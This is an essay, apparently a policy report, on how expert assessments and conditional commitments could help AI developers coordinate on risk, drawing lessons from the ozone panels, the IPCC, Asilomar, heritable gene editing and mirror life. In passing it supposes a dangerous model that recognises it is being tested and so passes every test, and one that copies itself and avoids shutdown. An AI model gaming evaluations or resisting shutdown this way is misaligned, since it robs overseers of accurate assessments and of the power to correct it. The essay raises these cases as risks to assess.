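Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg explain in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that, by a theorem of Robert Aumann, rational people must arrive at the same estimate if they start with identical probabilities and have common knowledge of each other's rationality and current estimates. The theorem does not rule out lasting disagreement of this kind, because people may start with different probabilities.

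The two groups' final medians, 0.12% for the sceptics and 20% for the concerned group, show how shared evidence can widen a disagreement. As odds, they are about 1 to 830 and 1 to 4. Suppose both groups learn of something that is ten times as likely if AI is going to cause a catastrophe as if it isn't. Each should multiply its odds by ten, which raises the sceptics to 1.2% and the concerned group to 71%. The gap grows from 20 percentage points to 70, even though both groups saw the same evidence, agreed about its strength and reasoned correctly. If the evidence were a thousand times as likely, the sceptics would reach 55% and the concerned group 99.6%, so the gap narrows again when the evidence is strong enough. But evidence that strong may be hard to get before a catastrophe happens.

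People may also disagree about what the evidence means, in which case even unlimited evidence may not bring them to agree. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, proved that very slight uncertainty about how to interpret signals can leave two rational people with permanently and substantially different beliefs. In one of their examples, a search for a secret weapons programme, radioactive traces at three sites look like proof, but traces at every site in the country suggest that the instrument is faulty.

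A made-up example shows how this could happen with AI. Two assessors each think there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous. A safe model passes every test. A dangerous one has a 50% chance of passing each test, unless it can recognise that it is being tested, in which case it passes them all. One assessor thinks a dangerous model would have a 1% chance of being able to do this, and the other thinks 50%. After ten passes, the first puts the chance of danger at 0.27% and the second at 11.1%. After a thousand passes, the figures are 0.25% and 11.1%. More tests of the same kind would barely change either estimate. A way to find out whether models recognise tests would help, since that is what the two assessors disagree about.

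Acemoglu and colleagues also find that when the uncertainty is small, the two people's beliefs can become very close and stay that way for a long time before separating again. This happens because early evidence settles the broad questions, while the meaning of later evidence depends on finer points of interpretation. Members of a joint assessment panel who agree today might therefore disagree after another five years of data.

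Some apparent disagreement comes from asking for a single number. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, gives the example of a die that has a star on one side and might have one on three others. Two people who know exactly this much can still give different chances of rolling a star. A person who counts only the known star will say 1/6, while a person who counts every side that could have one will say 4/6. CSET argues that this kind of ignorance is the main form of uncertainty in AI risk, so it may be better to report both figures.

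In the tournament's separate survey of the public, asking for the risk of extinction as odds ("1 in so many") instead of a percentage lowered estimates by six orders of magnitude, according to a comment on the institute's announcement. An employee of the institute replied that the effect had surprised the organisers and was probably smaller for the experts and superforecasters.

People don't need to agree on a probability to want the same policy. One sceptic in Rosenberg and colleagues' study said that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity should lead to the same response as a 25% chance, since both are far too high. Someone who would act at a 1% risk and someone who would act at a 20% risk can still disagree about almost everything else.

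### A date, a range or a warning sign

How much foresight a shared assessment needs depends on how developers are meant to use it. To agree on a day to stop, just before models become dangerous, they would need to predict that date to within months, because the leading developers are at most months apart. No forecasts on record come close to that accuracy. The median expert's 25th-to-75th percentile range for the arrival of AGI spans 26 years.

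A forecast that gives a range of years is enough for slow preparations that do little harm if they turn out to be early, such as training inspectors, drafting a treaty or funding research on defences. It is much less useful for deciding whether to train the next model. The students in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment stopped cooperating when the danger could begin anywhere within a wide range, and a developer told to expect trouble between 2039 and 2065 can reasonably hope that its 2027 model will be harmless.

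The remaining possibility is to agree on a warning sign in advance. Adversarial collaborations partly work this way, because both sides say beforehand which results would change their views, which makes those results harder to explain away. In Rosenberg and colleagues' study, the METR question mattered to both groups. A finding of dangerous abilities would have made the sceptics more worried, while years without one would have reassured the concerned participants.

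The changes of mind would have been small, though. Rosenberg and colleagues give an example of a question about as informative as the better ones, in which a sceptic's forecast starts at 1% and moves to 3.4% if the event happens or 0.4% if it doesn't. Most of the other leading questions mattered mostly to one side. Concerned participants wanted to know about progress in making AI do what people intend, while sceptics wanted to know about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power in harmful ways. A list of warning signs that both sides take seriously would probably need entries from each.

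### Rules that wait for the evidence

Even if they can't predict when a capability will arrive, developers can agree on a capability threshold and on the step they will take when a model reaches it. Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, called such promises "if-then commitments" in 2024. People who disagree about whether the capability will arrive in 2027 or 2060 can still sign the same commitment.

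Executives who disagree about a risk may even find it easier to sign a conditional promise, and neither has to persuade the other. Suppose the promise is to pause, at a cost of $10 billion, if a model learns to copy itself and avoid shutdown within five years. A sceptical executive who sees a 2% chance of this expects the promise to cost $200 million. A worried one who sees a 60% chance expects it to cost $6 billion, but thinks the pause would be well worth the money.

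Such rules still need some prediction. Somebody has to choose the capabilities, and a danger that nobody thought of won't be on the list. The alarm also has to go off early enough for the response to be ready. Suppose models become dangerous once they can complete 64-hour tasks, and the safeguards take a year to build. If the length of task models can complete doubles every six months, the alarm should go off at 16 hours. If it doubles every three months, the alarm should go off at four hours, because a 16-hour alarm would leave only six months.

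If the alarm is set at four hours to be safe and growth turns out to be slow, it will go off two years before the danger instead of one. Developers who have paused a year too early will be harder to convince next time. Forecasters who expect too much of AI make such an early pause more likely.

This is far easier than predicting the date of AGI, because the drafters need to know only roughly how fast one measured ability will grow over the next year or two, and they will soon find out whether they were right. The panel's forecasts at that distance have looked cautious. The median expert was too low on the programming test, and by May METR's figure had almost reached the median forecast for the end of 2026. The drafters could allow for this by using a forecast from the faster end of the panel. On the programming test, for instance, a quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60% by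 2030, while the median expert expected 33%. The rule could also require a review every few months, with a lower alarm if progress speeds up.

It is harder to hold a developer to the condition for a pause once its own model has met it. The company then has a strong financial reason to find fault with the test, and its objections may be correct. Developers therefore have to agree on who runs the test and what counts as a positive result before any of them knows whose model will be first to produce one.

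## Assessment panels for the ozone layer and the climate

The Montreal Protocol, which governments signed in 1987, limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Its members must review those limits at least every four years, and must convene panels of experts to assess new evidence before each review. In 1988 two UN agencies set up a standing body to assess evidence on the climate, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC).

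Since then the world has almost stopped making the worst ozone-depleting chemicals, while greenhouse gas emissions have risen by more than half. Governments had expert reports on both problems, so having them can't explain the difference.

### From a hypothesis to a phase-out

Industrial chemists developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in 1928 as non-toxic replacements for the dangerous gases in home refrigerators. By the 1970s, more than half of CFC production went into spray cans, toys and other minor products. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs rise intact into the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and frees their chlorine. One chlorine atom can destroy many ozone molecules because the reaction does not use it up. CFCs also stay in the air for decades or centuries, so the damage would continue long after people stopped releasing them.

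The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, but they seemed much harder to replace in their other uses. Edward Parson's *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change* (Issues in Science and Technology) describes two attempts to measure the difficulty. In 1979 the Rand Corporation concluded that the country could cut its CFC use by at most 25%, whatever the cost, and a committee of the National Academy of Sciences put the limit at 50%. Both drew on information from industry, and supporters of deeper cuts didn't know enough to contradict it. *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* (DeSombre, 2000) reports that DuPont, the largest producer, stopped looking for substitutes soon afterwards and started again only in 1986.

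In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research and to unspecified "appropriate" measures. Two months later British scientists reported that the ozone layer over Antarctica was thinning sharply every spring. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol before anyone had established that CFCs were the cause of the thinning.

The Protocol's original limits would have let chlorine in the stratosphere keep increasing, so governments tightened them repeatedly. *Synthesis of the Reports of the Scientific, Environmental Effects, and Technology* (Albritton and Kuijpers, 1999) presents the panels' findings alongside the decisions that followed. The Copenhagen decisions were the first under which chlorine would peak.

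| Meeting | What experts had reported | What governments decided |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Growing emissions would probably cause large ozone losses in later decades | Developed countries would halve their use of the main CFCs by 1999 |
| London, 1990 | Chlorine and bromine from human activity had caused the Antarctic hole | Developed countries would end their use of CFCs by 2000, and a fund would help poorer ones |
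| Copenhagen, 1992 | Substitutes would allow a virtual phase-out of CFCs between 1995 and 1997 | The deadline moved forward to 1996 |
| Vienna, 1995, and Montreal, 1997 | Most uses of the pesticide methyl bromide had alternatives | Developed countries would phase it out sooner, and developing countries accepted a schedule |

An unusual voting rule made this speed possible. DeSombre explains that two-thirds of the members, including majorities of both developed and developing countries, can bring forward the deadline for a chemical that the treaty already covers. The new deadline binds all members, including those that voted against it, six months after notification. Adding a chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Members amended the treaty again in 2016, when they agreed to cut HFCs. HFCs had replaced earlier substitutes and are harmless to ozone but strongly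 warm the climate, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 2–7 July 2023* (2023).

By 2002, Parson could report a 95% reduction in ozone-depleting chemicals. The ozone layer is recovering much more slowly. According to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025), ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over Antarctica and by 2040 over most of the world. The 2026 ozone hole was the largest in a decade, mainly because of the weather. Paul Newman, who leads NASA's ozone research team, estimated that it would have been one to two million square miles larger if the chemicals were still at their peak, according to ABC Audio's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026).

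### What the technology panels did

The organisers of the first technology panel in 1988 decided that companies had most of the knowledge they needed. They set up a separate working group for each major use of ozone-depleting chemicals, such as refrigeration, foams, solvents and fire extinguishers, and filled the groups mostly with engineers from companies that used the chemicals. Until 1990, they excluded companies that made CFCs, because negotiators distrusted those producers.

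The engineers went through the uses one at a time, asking what could replace the chemical in each case and how soon. Fire extinguishers, for example, contained halons, which harm ozone even more than CFCs do. Halons were difficult to replace for fighting real fires, but the panel found that firefighters could stop releasing them in training and equipment tests. Electronics firms used a CFC to clean circuit boards, but turned out to be able to clean them without any similar chemical. By 1998 the work involved 230 experts from 46 countries.

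The panel had no power to set limits. Under its terms of reference, which the UNEP Ozone Secretariat publishes, it "does not evaluate policy issues and does not recommend policy". It told governments how large a cut was feasible and left them to decide. According to Parson, it often reported that cuts could go further and faster than people had believed, and these judgements usually proved accurate or slightly cautious.

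Companies don't normally lend their best engineers to their regulators. Parson argues that they did so here because the 50% cut governments had already adopted in the 1987 treaty threatened firms that depended on CFCs. In the working groups, their engineers could solve the problem together, with protection from antitrust law, and learn early where the market was going. The groups also included people with conflicting interests. A company that sold an alternative gained from a fast phase-out and might exaggerate how well its product worked, but the customers who would have to pay for it were in the same groups and understood the technology.

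Some panel members changed practice in their own industries. DeSombre cites Owen Greene's account of oil and gas company representatives who served on panels about halons and then changed how their companies fought fires. The rest of their industry eventually followed.

### Separating the panels from everything else

Several other pressures also favoured phasing out the chemicals. The Protocol banned trade in them with countries that had not joined. In 1990 the US began taxing ozone-depleting chemicals, and by the mid-1990s many of them cost three times what they would have without the tax. Some observers credit the tax more than the treaty's limits. The Multilateral Fund paid developing countries' extra costs, as Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–11 July 2025* (2025) describes.

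It also helped that few companies made CFCs. DuPont had a quarter of the world market in the late 1970s, according to Pielke's *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg*. American producers came to support an international treaty because they expected strict rules at home and wanted foreign competitors to face the same costs. They could also expect to sell the replacements, such as HFCs. C2ES (2015), an American think tank, notes that a few multinational chemical companies at first held the patents on making HFCs.

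The substitutes were partly a result of the treaty. In 1986 the American industry association said it did not expect fully satisfactory substitutes in the foreseeable future, and many that later appeared sold for five to ten times the price of CFCs. No company would have developed them without customers who had to buy them. In 1988, a year after the Protocol, DuPont and others announced competitively priced substitutes for some uses.

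The panels' success seems to have depended partly on a credible threat of regulation. Experts examined the American CFC industry in 1979 and concluded that it could cut its CFC use by half at most. Ten years later, experts studying the same uses began to find that nearly all of them could end. Technology had advanced, but the binding cut had also given engineers a reason to look for replacements and to discuss what they found. Parson found that when panel members thought they could block further controls, few serious experts took part and the reports were weak. Those cases also had trade sanctions and panels, but the threat of regulation did not seem credible.

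The best evidence that the panels had a separate effect comes from methods that nobody could patent. Chemical companies had good reason to promote a new solvent, but not to tell customers that they could manage without one. The panels brought together users who had learned to do without and users who hadn't. C2ES adds that unpatented solutions reduced demand for new chemicals and held down their price. This suggests that the panels made the phase-out faster and cheaper, but we can only guess by how much, because no treaty had the same sanctions without the panels.

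### The IPCC's procedure and record

The IPCC reviews published studies and does no research of its own. Its three working groups cover the physical science, the effects of climate change and ways to limit it. For each report, governments approve an outline and nominate authors, who work unpaid. Experts comment on a first draft, and experts and governments comment on a second. Delegates from the 195 member governments then meet the authors and go through a short summary for policymakers line by line until nobody objects. More than 700 authors and thousands of reviewers took part in the sixth round of reports, from 2015 to 2023 (Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues, 2025, *Four scenarios for an IPCC navigating Artificial Intelligence*).

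A government that has approved a sentence in an assessment's summary can't easily dispute it later. Buck and colleagues observe that delegates at UN climate talks usually don't question the approved summaries. Line-by-line approval thus makes the summary common knowledge among governments.

Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*, warn that line-by-line approval also slows the work and lets governments influence what a summary emphasises or softens. By contrast, *Introduction to the special issue on ozone layer protection and climate change* (2023) attributes part of the Protocol's success to the ozone panels' expert advice, which reached governments "unedited and uncensored for political convenience".

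IPCC reports preceded the UN climate convention of 1992, the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 and the Paris Agreement of 2015. *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026) reports that their findings contributed to the Paris commitment to try to limit warming to 1.5°C, and that international courts have cited them. The IPCC's direct influence is clearer in Britain. In October 2018 the IPCC reported that holding warming to 1.5°C would require carbon dioxide emissions to reach net zero around 2050. A week later the British government asked its official climate advisers whether to change its target. They drew on the report to recommend net zero by 2050, and Parliament made that target law in June 2019. The law's effect on emissions is harder to establish, because they had already been falling for decades.

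The IPCC estimates that annual global greenhouse gas emissions rose from the equivalent of about 38 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 1990, the year of its first report, to about 59 billion in 2019. Throughout that period, governments kept approving summaries of the reports that explained the danger. Emissions might have risen faster without the reports.

Ignorance can't explain much of that. Fossil fuels still supply about four-fifths of the world's energy, and for most of the period the alternatives cost more. China and India, where emissions grew quickly, had no binding limits under the Kyoto Protocol. The US never ratified it and Canada announced in 2011 that it was leaving, and neither country was penalised.

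Parson thought the IPCC's own methods were also partly to blame. Writing in 2002, he contrasted its strong reports on atmospheric science with its vague ones on how to cut emissions. Large teams of mostly academic authors wrote the emissions reports around broad themes, with very little help from industry, so an engineer in a cement works would have learned little from them. He proposed dividing the problem into pieces small enough for something like the ozone panels. Solar power did later become a cheap substitute, but by another path. Its cost fell by about 85% during the 2010s, after years of subsidies and growing production.

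Governments disagree about when the next three IPCC reports should come out. Many developed countries and most of the countries in greatest danger from climate change want all three by 2028, in time for a UN review of progress under the Paris Agreement. Saudi Arabia, India, Russia and others want two of them in 2029. A meeting in Addis Ababa in October 2026 was the sixth since 2024 to end without a timetable, according to Asianet Newsable's *Deadlock Over Climate Science Schedule Raises Fresh Questions* (2026). The US, which had been the IPCC's biggest funder, had left that January. In December the remaining members agreed on a 2027 budget but postponed the timetable again, according to Down To Earth's *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (2026).

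### Why some assessments influence policy

The political scientist Peter Haas argues that networks of experts, which he calls epistemic communities, can shape policy. Their members share an understanding of what causes a problem, standards for judging evidence and a policy they want to see. When officials are uncertain, they turn to such experts, and some of the experts become officials themselves. Haas applied the idea to ozone in *Banning Chlorofluorocarbons* (1992).

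DuPont's change of course is good evidence that a shared assessment can change a company's decision. In early March 1988 the company's chairman told three US senators that the science did not justify dramatic cuts in CFC emissions. On 15 March a panel that NASA had convened reported that ozone was declining over the northern hemisphere as well as over Antarctica. Nine days later DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. A new treaty and the prospect of selling substitutes surely made the decision easier, but both already existed before March.

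Haas's account has difficulty explaining why climate scientists had far less effect on emissions than ozone scientists did, although their community was at least as large and well connected. Detlef Sprinz and Tapani Vaahtoranta (1994) proposed that countries' interests matter more, and that countries push for a treaty when pollution harms them badly and they can reduce it cheaply.

David Cash, William Clark, Ronald Mitchell and their co-authors studied the assessments instead, comparing many cases, including acid rain in Europe and seasonal forecasts for farmers in Zimbabwe. In *Knowledge Systems for Sustainable Development* (2003) and later work, they argued that an assessment has influence when its users find that it bears on a decision they face (salience), trust the science (credibility) and think the process treated them fairly (legitimacy).

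Improving one quality can damage another, as the IPCC's dispute shows. Joyce Kimutai, a climate scientist who represents Kenya, told Reuters that a very quick process "wouldn't be inclusive", which is a complaint about legitimacy. Joeri Rogelj, a Belgian author, replied in effect that reports are useless if they come too late for the people who need them. Researchers usually judge these qualities after they know the result, which weakens the theory. If they call an assessment salient because governments acted on it, its salience can't explain why those governments acted. The theory also doesn't explain why a government would act on a report that it finds relevant, sound and fair but expensive to follow.

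The economist Scott Barrett argued in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that a treaty works only if it changes what countries gain by joining and complying. The US Environmental Protection Agency had estimated that the Montreal Protocol's original cuts would cost the country about $21 billion and bring it well over $1 trillion in benefits, mostly from preventing skin cancer deaths, even if no other country acted. By those figures, the US gained from cutting CFCs whatever other countries did, so it was in neither a prisoner's dilemma nor an assurance game.

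Other countries had less to gain, and for them the trade ban mattered. Suppose a country earns $30 million a year from making CFCs and loses $2 million of trade a year for each country in the treaty. It will stay out while there are fewer than 15 members and join once there are more. A fairly small group of early members can therefore start a rush to join. The Kyoto Protocol had no such mechanism, and its failure fits Barrett's argument well.

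His theory explains the difference between the two cases better than the others do. Its main gap is that it assumes the costs were known, when almost everyone misjudged them in 1979. The panels helped show how cheap the phase-out could be, and made it cheaper still by solving technical problems. But the two cases differ in too many ways to establish how much each cause contributed. Benedick (1999), the former chief American negotiator, complained about "revisionists" who dismissed the Montreal Protocol as an easy victory. Success didn't look easy in 1986, though DeSombre is probably right that the protocol also benefited from a good deal of luck.

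### How AI compares

| Feature | Ozone | Climate | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | Few producers, many users | Billions of emitters | Few developers and chip suppliers, many users |
| Cost of restraint | Small compared with the benefits | Large, across the whole economy | Large, especially for a developer acting alone |
| Substitutes | Available within a few years of the treaty | Expensive until recently | None for general capability |
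| Ease of monitoring | Air samples show total emissions | Air samples and fuel records | Data centres are visible, but most work inside them is not |
| Speed of change | Decades | Decades | Weeks or months |

AI development most resembles the ozone case in having few actors, in this case developers and chip suppliers. A refusal to sell chips could therefore have some of the effect that the trade ban had, at least until China makes its own chips in large quantities.

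On cost, AI is closer to climate than to ozone. DuPont could stop selling CFCs and sell the same customers a substitute, but an AI developer that stops at a given level of capability has no equivalent product to offer, and its customers can go to a rival. Countries also want AI for the power it could give them over others, a motive that was absent for CFCs and is weaker in the case of climate. Safer designs might be a partial substitute if they could do nearly everything that customers and armed forces wanted from the riskier ones.

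This rivalry would make it hard to copy the technology panels. Parson found that experts stopped sharing information when a panel's verdict might bring large gains or losses to particular firms. A panel that judged which training methods were too dangerous would put AI developers in that position. Engineers might speak more freely about how to protect a model's parameters from theft, because every developer that keeps its parameters secret wants that protection and a shared solution would favour none of them. They would also need a reason to take part. The ozone engineers did so because governments had already agreed on a 50% cut, and an AI panel without a comparable rule could end up like the studies of 1979. Proposals for an "IPCC for AI" mostly follow the other kind of panel, which is better at producing agreement about a problem than at finding ways to solve it.

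AI differs most from ozone and climate in how it can be monitored. Anyone with the right instrument can measure CFCs in the air, but air sampling can't detect secret training runs. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of one banned CFC had started rising again, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Cheating had also been common in the 1990s, when smugglers supplied up to 20% of the CFCs in use, according to industry estimates. But ozone loss depends on total emissions, so the treaty could work despite some cheating. An agreement on AI would have much less room for error if a single model could cause a catastrophe.

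Finally, ozone and climate scientists have time to work slowly. Chlorine took decades to build up and would take decades to clear, so a report that arrived a year late did limited harm. The schedule that NOAA published for the 2026 ozone assessment required journals to have accepted every cited paper by 1 June, seven months before the report was due on 31 December. At the rate since early 2024, the most capable AI model would be overtaken about four times in those seven months.

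## Researchers and firms that set a common course: biology and semiconductors

The ozone panels advised governments that had already agreed on a binding cut. Sometimes the people who make a technology have tried to set its course themselves, without a treaty. Biologists have done this to restrain one another's research, and chipmakers have done it to speed up progress.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA out of one organism and join it to DNA from another, making what they call recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put genes from a tumour-causing monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, but gave up the experiment after colleagues objected that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer. Two years later, according to Time's *Doomsday*, other scientists were asking for plasmids (small rings of DNA that can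 carry genes into bacteria) to do exactly what Berg had decided not to do.

In July 1974 eleven leading researchers published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), which asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The researchers also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to consider setting up a committee to study the hazards and write guidelines. They called for an international meeting early the next year. They admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

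Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The request was modest because it covered only some of the possible experiments, and researchers knew a meeting would reconsider it within months.

About 150 scientists attended that meeting, held in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975) allowed most of the work to resume with precautions that matched its estimated risk. Low-risk work required little more than a closed door, a safety cabinet and a ban on sucking liquids into tubes by mouth. High-risk work required airlocks, showers and filtered air. The participants also wanted researchers to use bacteria too weak to survive outside the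 laboratory, and postponed a few experiments, including any with genes from highly dangerous microbes.

The participants openly disagreed about how large the risks were, but a sliding scale let them agree on precautions. They decided to start with strict rules and adjust them as evidence came in. The NIH issued guidelines in June 1976 and began to relax them in 1978. In 1979 government scientists reported that bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse tumour virus were far less infectious to mice than the virus itself. By the early 1980s most experiments were exempt. Nobody has traced an outbreak of disease to this research, either because the precautions worked or because they were unnecessary, as many biologists came to believe.

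The 1974 moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments was easy to follow for reasons that had little to do with the strength of the evidence. Few laboratories could do the experiments, and the scientists who signed the call for a moratorium included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had developed the basic method. Public agencies paid for nearly all the work, so after 1976 a researcher who ignored the guidelines could lose a grant. The technique also had no practical application when the scientists met at Asilomar, so there was nothing to sell.

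The last of these conditions soon changed. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in April 1976, two months before the guidelines came out. The guidelines bound only institutions that took NIH money. Members of Congress proposed several laws to cover companies too, but none passed. By then several groups were racing to make human insulin in bacteria. In 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, used a plasmid for insulin work before the NIH had certified it. They said they destroyed the results and started again. Genentech and its partners built their insulin gene from chemicals, which the guidelines restricted much less than copying a natural human gene, and they succeeded in 1978. A rival group from Harvard, which was copying the natural gene, had to fly to a high-security laboratory in England for strict enough containment. So the guidelines held up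 after commercial money arrived, with at least one lapse, and they influenced which method won, but they don't seem to have slowed the race much.

Critics have complained mostly about what the Asilomar meeting left out. The organisers kept to laboratory accidents and set aside biological weapons, the genetic alteration of people and the commercial use of the technique. Senator Edward Kennedy objected that scientists alone had decided to impose and then lift the pause. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT until a panel of residents had reviewed them. James Watson, on the other hand, came to regret signing the 1974 letter because he thought the danger was imaginary. The narrow agenda probably helped 150 people reach agreement in a few days, but it left the question of genetically altering people for later, when the method would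 be much cheaper.

### Heritable gene editing

A person born from a genetically edited embryo can pass the changes on to all their descendants. CRISPR, a gene-editing method introduced in 2012, made such edits easy enough for an ordinary laboratory to attempt. In December 2015 the science academies of the US, Britain and China held an international summit on human gene editing in Washington. David Baltimore, another signatory of the 1974 letter, chaired it. The organisers concluded that laboratory research on embryos could proceed, but that starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo would be irresponsible until scientists had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed on the use.

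In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced that twin girls had been born from embryos in which he had tried to disable a gene that HIV uses to enter cells. The news broke on the eve of a second summit, in Hong Kong, where he was due to speak.

He Jiankui knew about the scientific consensus on editing human embryos and claimed to be acting within it. In 2017 a committee of the US National Academies had listed strict conditions under which trials of heritable gene editing might one day be acceptable, and he cited its report in his own support. His experiment plainly failed the conditions, since doctors could already prevent a father with HIV from infecting his child. But once the experts had replaced "not yet" with a list of conditions, a man who wanted to go ahead could persuade himself that he met them. Several American scientists knew what he was planning, or that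 a pregnancy had begun. Some told him privately that they disapproved, but none raised a public alarm, and the consensus had no body to which they could have reported him.

The response to He Jiankui's experiment was more effective than the consensus had been. Chinese investigators found that he had forged an ethics approval, and in December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison. China later made it a crime to implant an edited embryo. When the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said in 2019 that he wanted to edit embryos too, Russia's health ministry called the idea premature, and he did not go ahead. By the time of a third summit, in March 2023, the only further edited baby announced was a third child from He's own experiment. Proposals for a global moratorium have not been adopted, though, and private investors have started to fund research. In 2025 the American company Preventive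 announced it had raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be made safe.

One breach did not lead to others, partly because He Jiankui's experiment gave him no advantage that other scientists had to match. They could condemn him without losing anything themselves, and most of the harm fell on three children. An AI developer that broke a joint limit might gain customers and a technical lead, leaving the developers that had kept to the limit worse off.

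### Mirror life

Many of life's molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand, but living things almost always use only one. Proteins consist of left-handed building blocks, while DNA is right-handed. Chemists can make the opposite forms, which are useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. A bacterium built entirely from these opposite forms would be mirror life, but nobody has made one.

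In December 2024, 38 scientists from ten countries argued in the journal Science that nobody should create mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural bacteria (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024, *Confronting risks of mirror life*). A 299-page technical report accompanied the paper. Immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shape of their molecules and might fail to notice a mirror bacterium. The viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not be able to attack it either. It would find less food it could digest, but perhaps enough to spread. It could cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants, with no way to recall it.

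The signatories included people who could have been expected to build mirror organisms. According to the essay *Biological risk from the mirror world*, the American geneticist George Church said in 2010 that mirror microbes could not infect us, and most of the scientists involved were sceptical of the danger at first. Several had regarded mirror organisms as a long-term goal. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation gave $4 million to a group of researchers, including Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, to design and build mirror cells. Adamala, the first name on the Science article, gave up the plan. Chinese and European funders had supported related work. Ireland (2026), in *Danger in the mirror*, reports that these projects have since shrunk or ended, and that the signatories don't believe anyone is now trying to make mirror bacteria.

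Institutions then responded fairly quickly:

| Date | Response |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Participants at a fiftieth-anniversary Asilomar conference sign a call not to create mirror life unless research shows it to be safe |
| 2025 | Several US funders say they won't pay for it, and a UNESCO ethics committee recommends a global moratorium |
| March 2026 | The UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers call the risks "extraordinarily high" and propose a global forum on governance |
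| July 2026 | The US government bans federal funding for creating mirror organisms |
| September 2026 | Researchers and policy specialists meet in Singapore to draft recommendations |

The American ban is the only item in the table with legal force. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibits federal money for experiments that make a biological agent more harmful, and a footnote adds mirror organisms to that category. A private company with its own laboratory may still attempt such work. But a university that takes federal money for any life sciences research must tell the government each year about dangerous experiments there that are funded by others. The policy's drafters acknowledged that stopping all such work would need a new law. In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026)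 recommend that the US start now on laws and treaties because these take so long.

Some scientists still doubt the danger, or at least the evidence for it. At a September 2025 workshop summarised in the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), speakers disagreed about whether the immune system would fail to detect a mirror cell and whether the cell could survive outdoors. One speaker thought it was too early to identify ways to reduce the risk. Computer simulations suggest that few existing antibiotics would work against mirror bacteria, but Ireland describes the evidence on immune evasion as less certain. Researchers could test immune evasion cheaply by exposing immune cells to mirror molecules, without making anything that reproduces. They could settle the largest question, whether a mirror bacterium would spread unchecked, only by building one.

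The main practical dispute is over where research should stop. Almost everyone accepts that nobody should make a mirror bacterium, but they disagree about the mirror ribosome, a reversed version of the machine that builds proteins in a cell. It would make useful drugs cheaper to produce, but would also be a large step towards a mirror cell. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity specialist, told Ireland he was disappointed that no moratorium existed yet. He would rather nobody made a mirror ribosome, but could accept one if its makers never put it into a cell. Scientists who co-hosted the Singapore meeting wrote in The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* that there was no consensus on how far back to draw the line, and proposed closer scrutiny with each step. AI developers would have the same difficulty, because most steps towards a dangerous model would also improve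 their products.

The warning may have succeeded partly because the capability was still far off. The technical report put it at least a decade away, and common estimates range from 10 to 30 years. A researcher who gave up mirror bacteria in 2024 therefore gave up a distant goal that no customers were waiting for. Restraint was also easier because mirror bacteria seem to offer few benefits, whereas nuclear weapons gave states a strategic advantage (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

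Yet distance can't be the whole explanation, because an earlier warning had little effect even though the capability was further off then. In 1992 a letter in Science pointed out that mirror organisms would be immune to attack from normal life and urged their future makers to consider this before they started. Funders paid for work on mirror cells anyway in 2019. By 2024 the argument was far more detailed, and some of the people making it were giving up their own plans, which probably made it harder to dismiss as an outsider's worry. The comparison is only suggestive, because the field had also advanced and a mirror cell no longer sounded like science fiction.

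Keeping to this course will get harder. In 2026 researchers at Adamala's university reported a synthetic cell, built from molecules of normal handedness, that copied its genome and divided for a few generations. Similar methods could make a mirror cell easier to build, and the signatories' promises don't bind others who may be able to build one in 2040. A reply to an earlier proposal, Issues in Science and Technology's *A Firebreak for Mirror Life*, objects that debate among well-meaning researchers does nothing to stop someone who wants to cause a catastrophe.

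The mirror-life case is encouraging for frontier AI, but mainly for capabilities that nobody is selling yet. Developers could more easily agree not to build a type of system that none of them has started on than agree to withdraw an existing one. Models that train their successors with no human able to follow the process are an example, although by late 2026 developers had already made some progress towards them.

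### The semiconductor roadmaps

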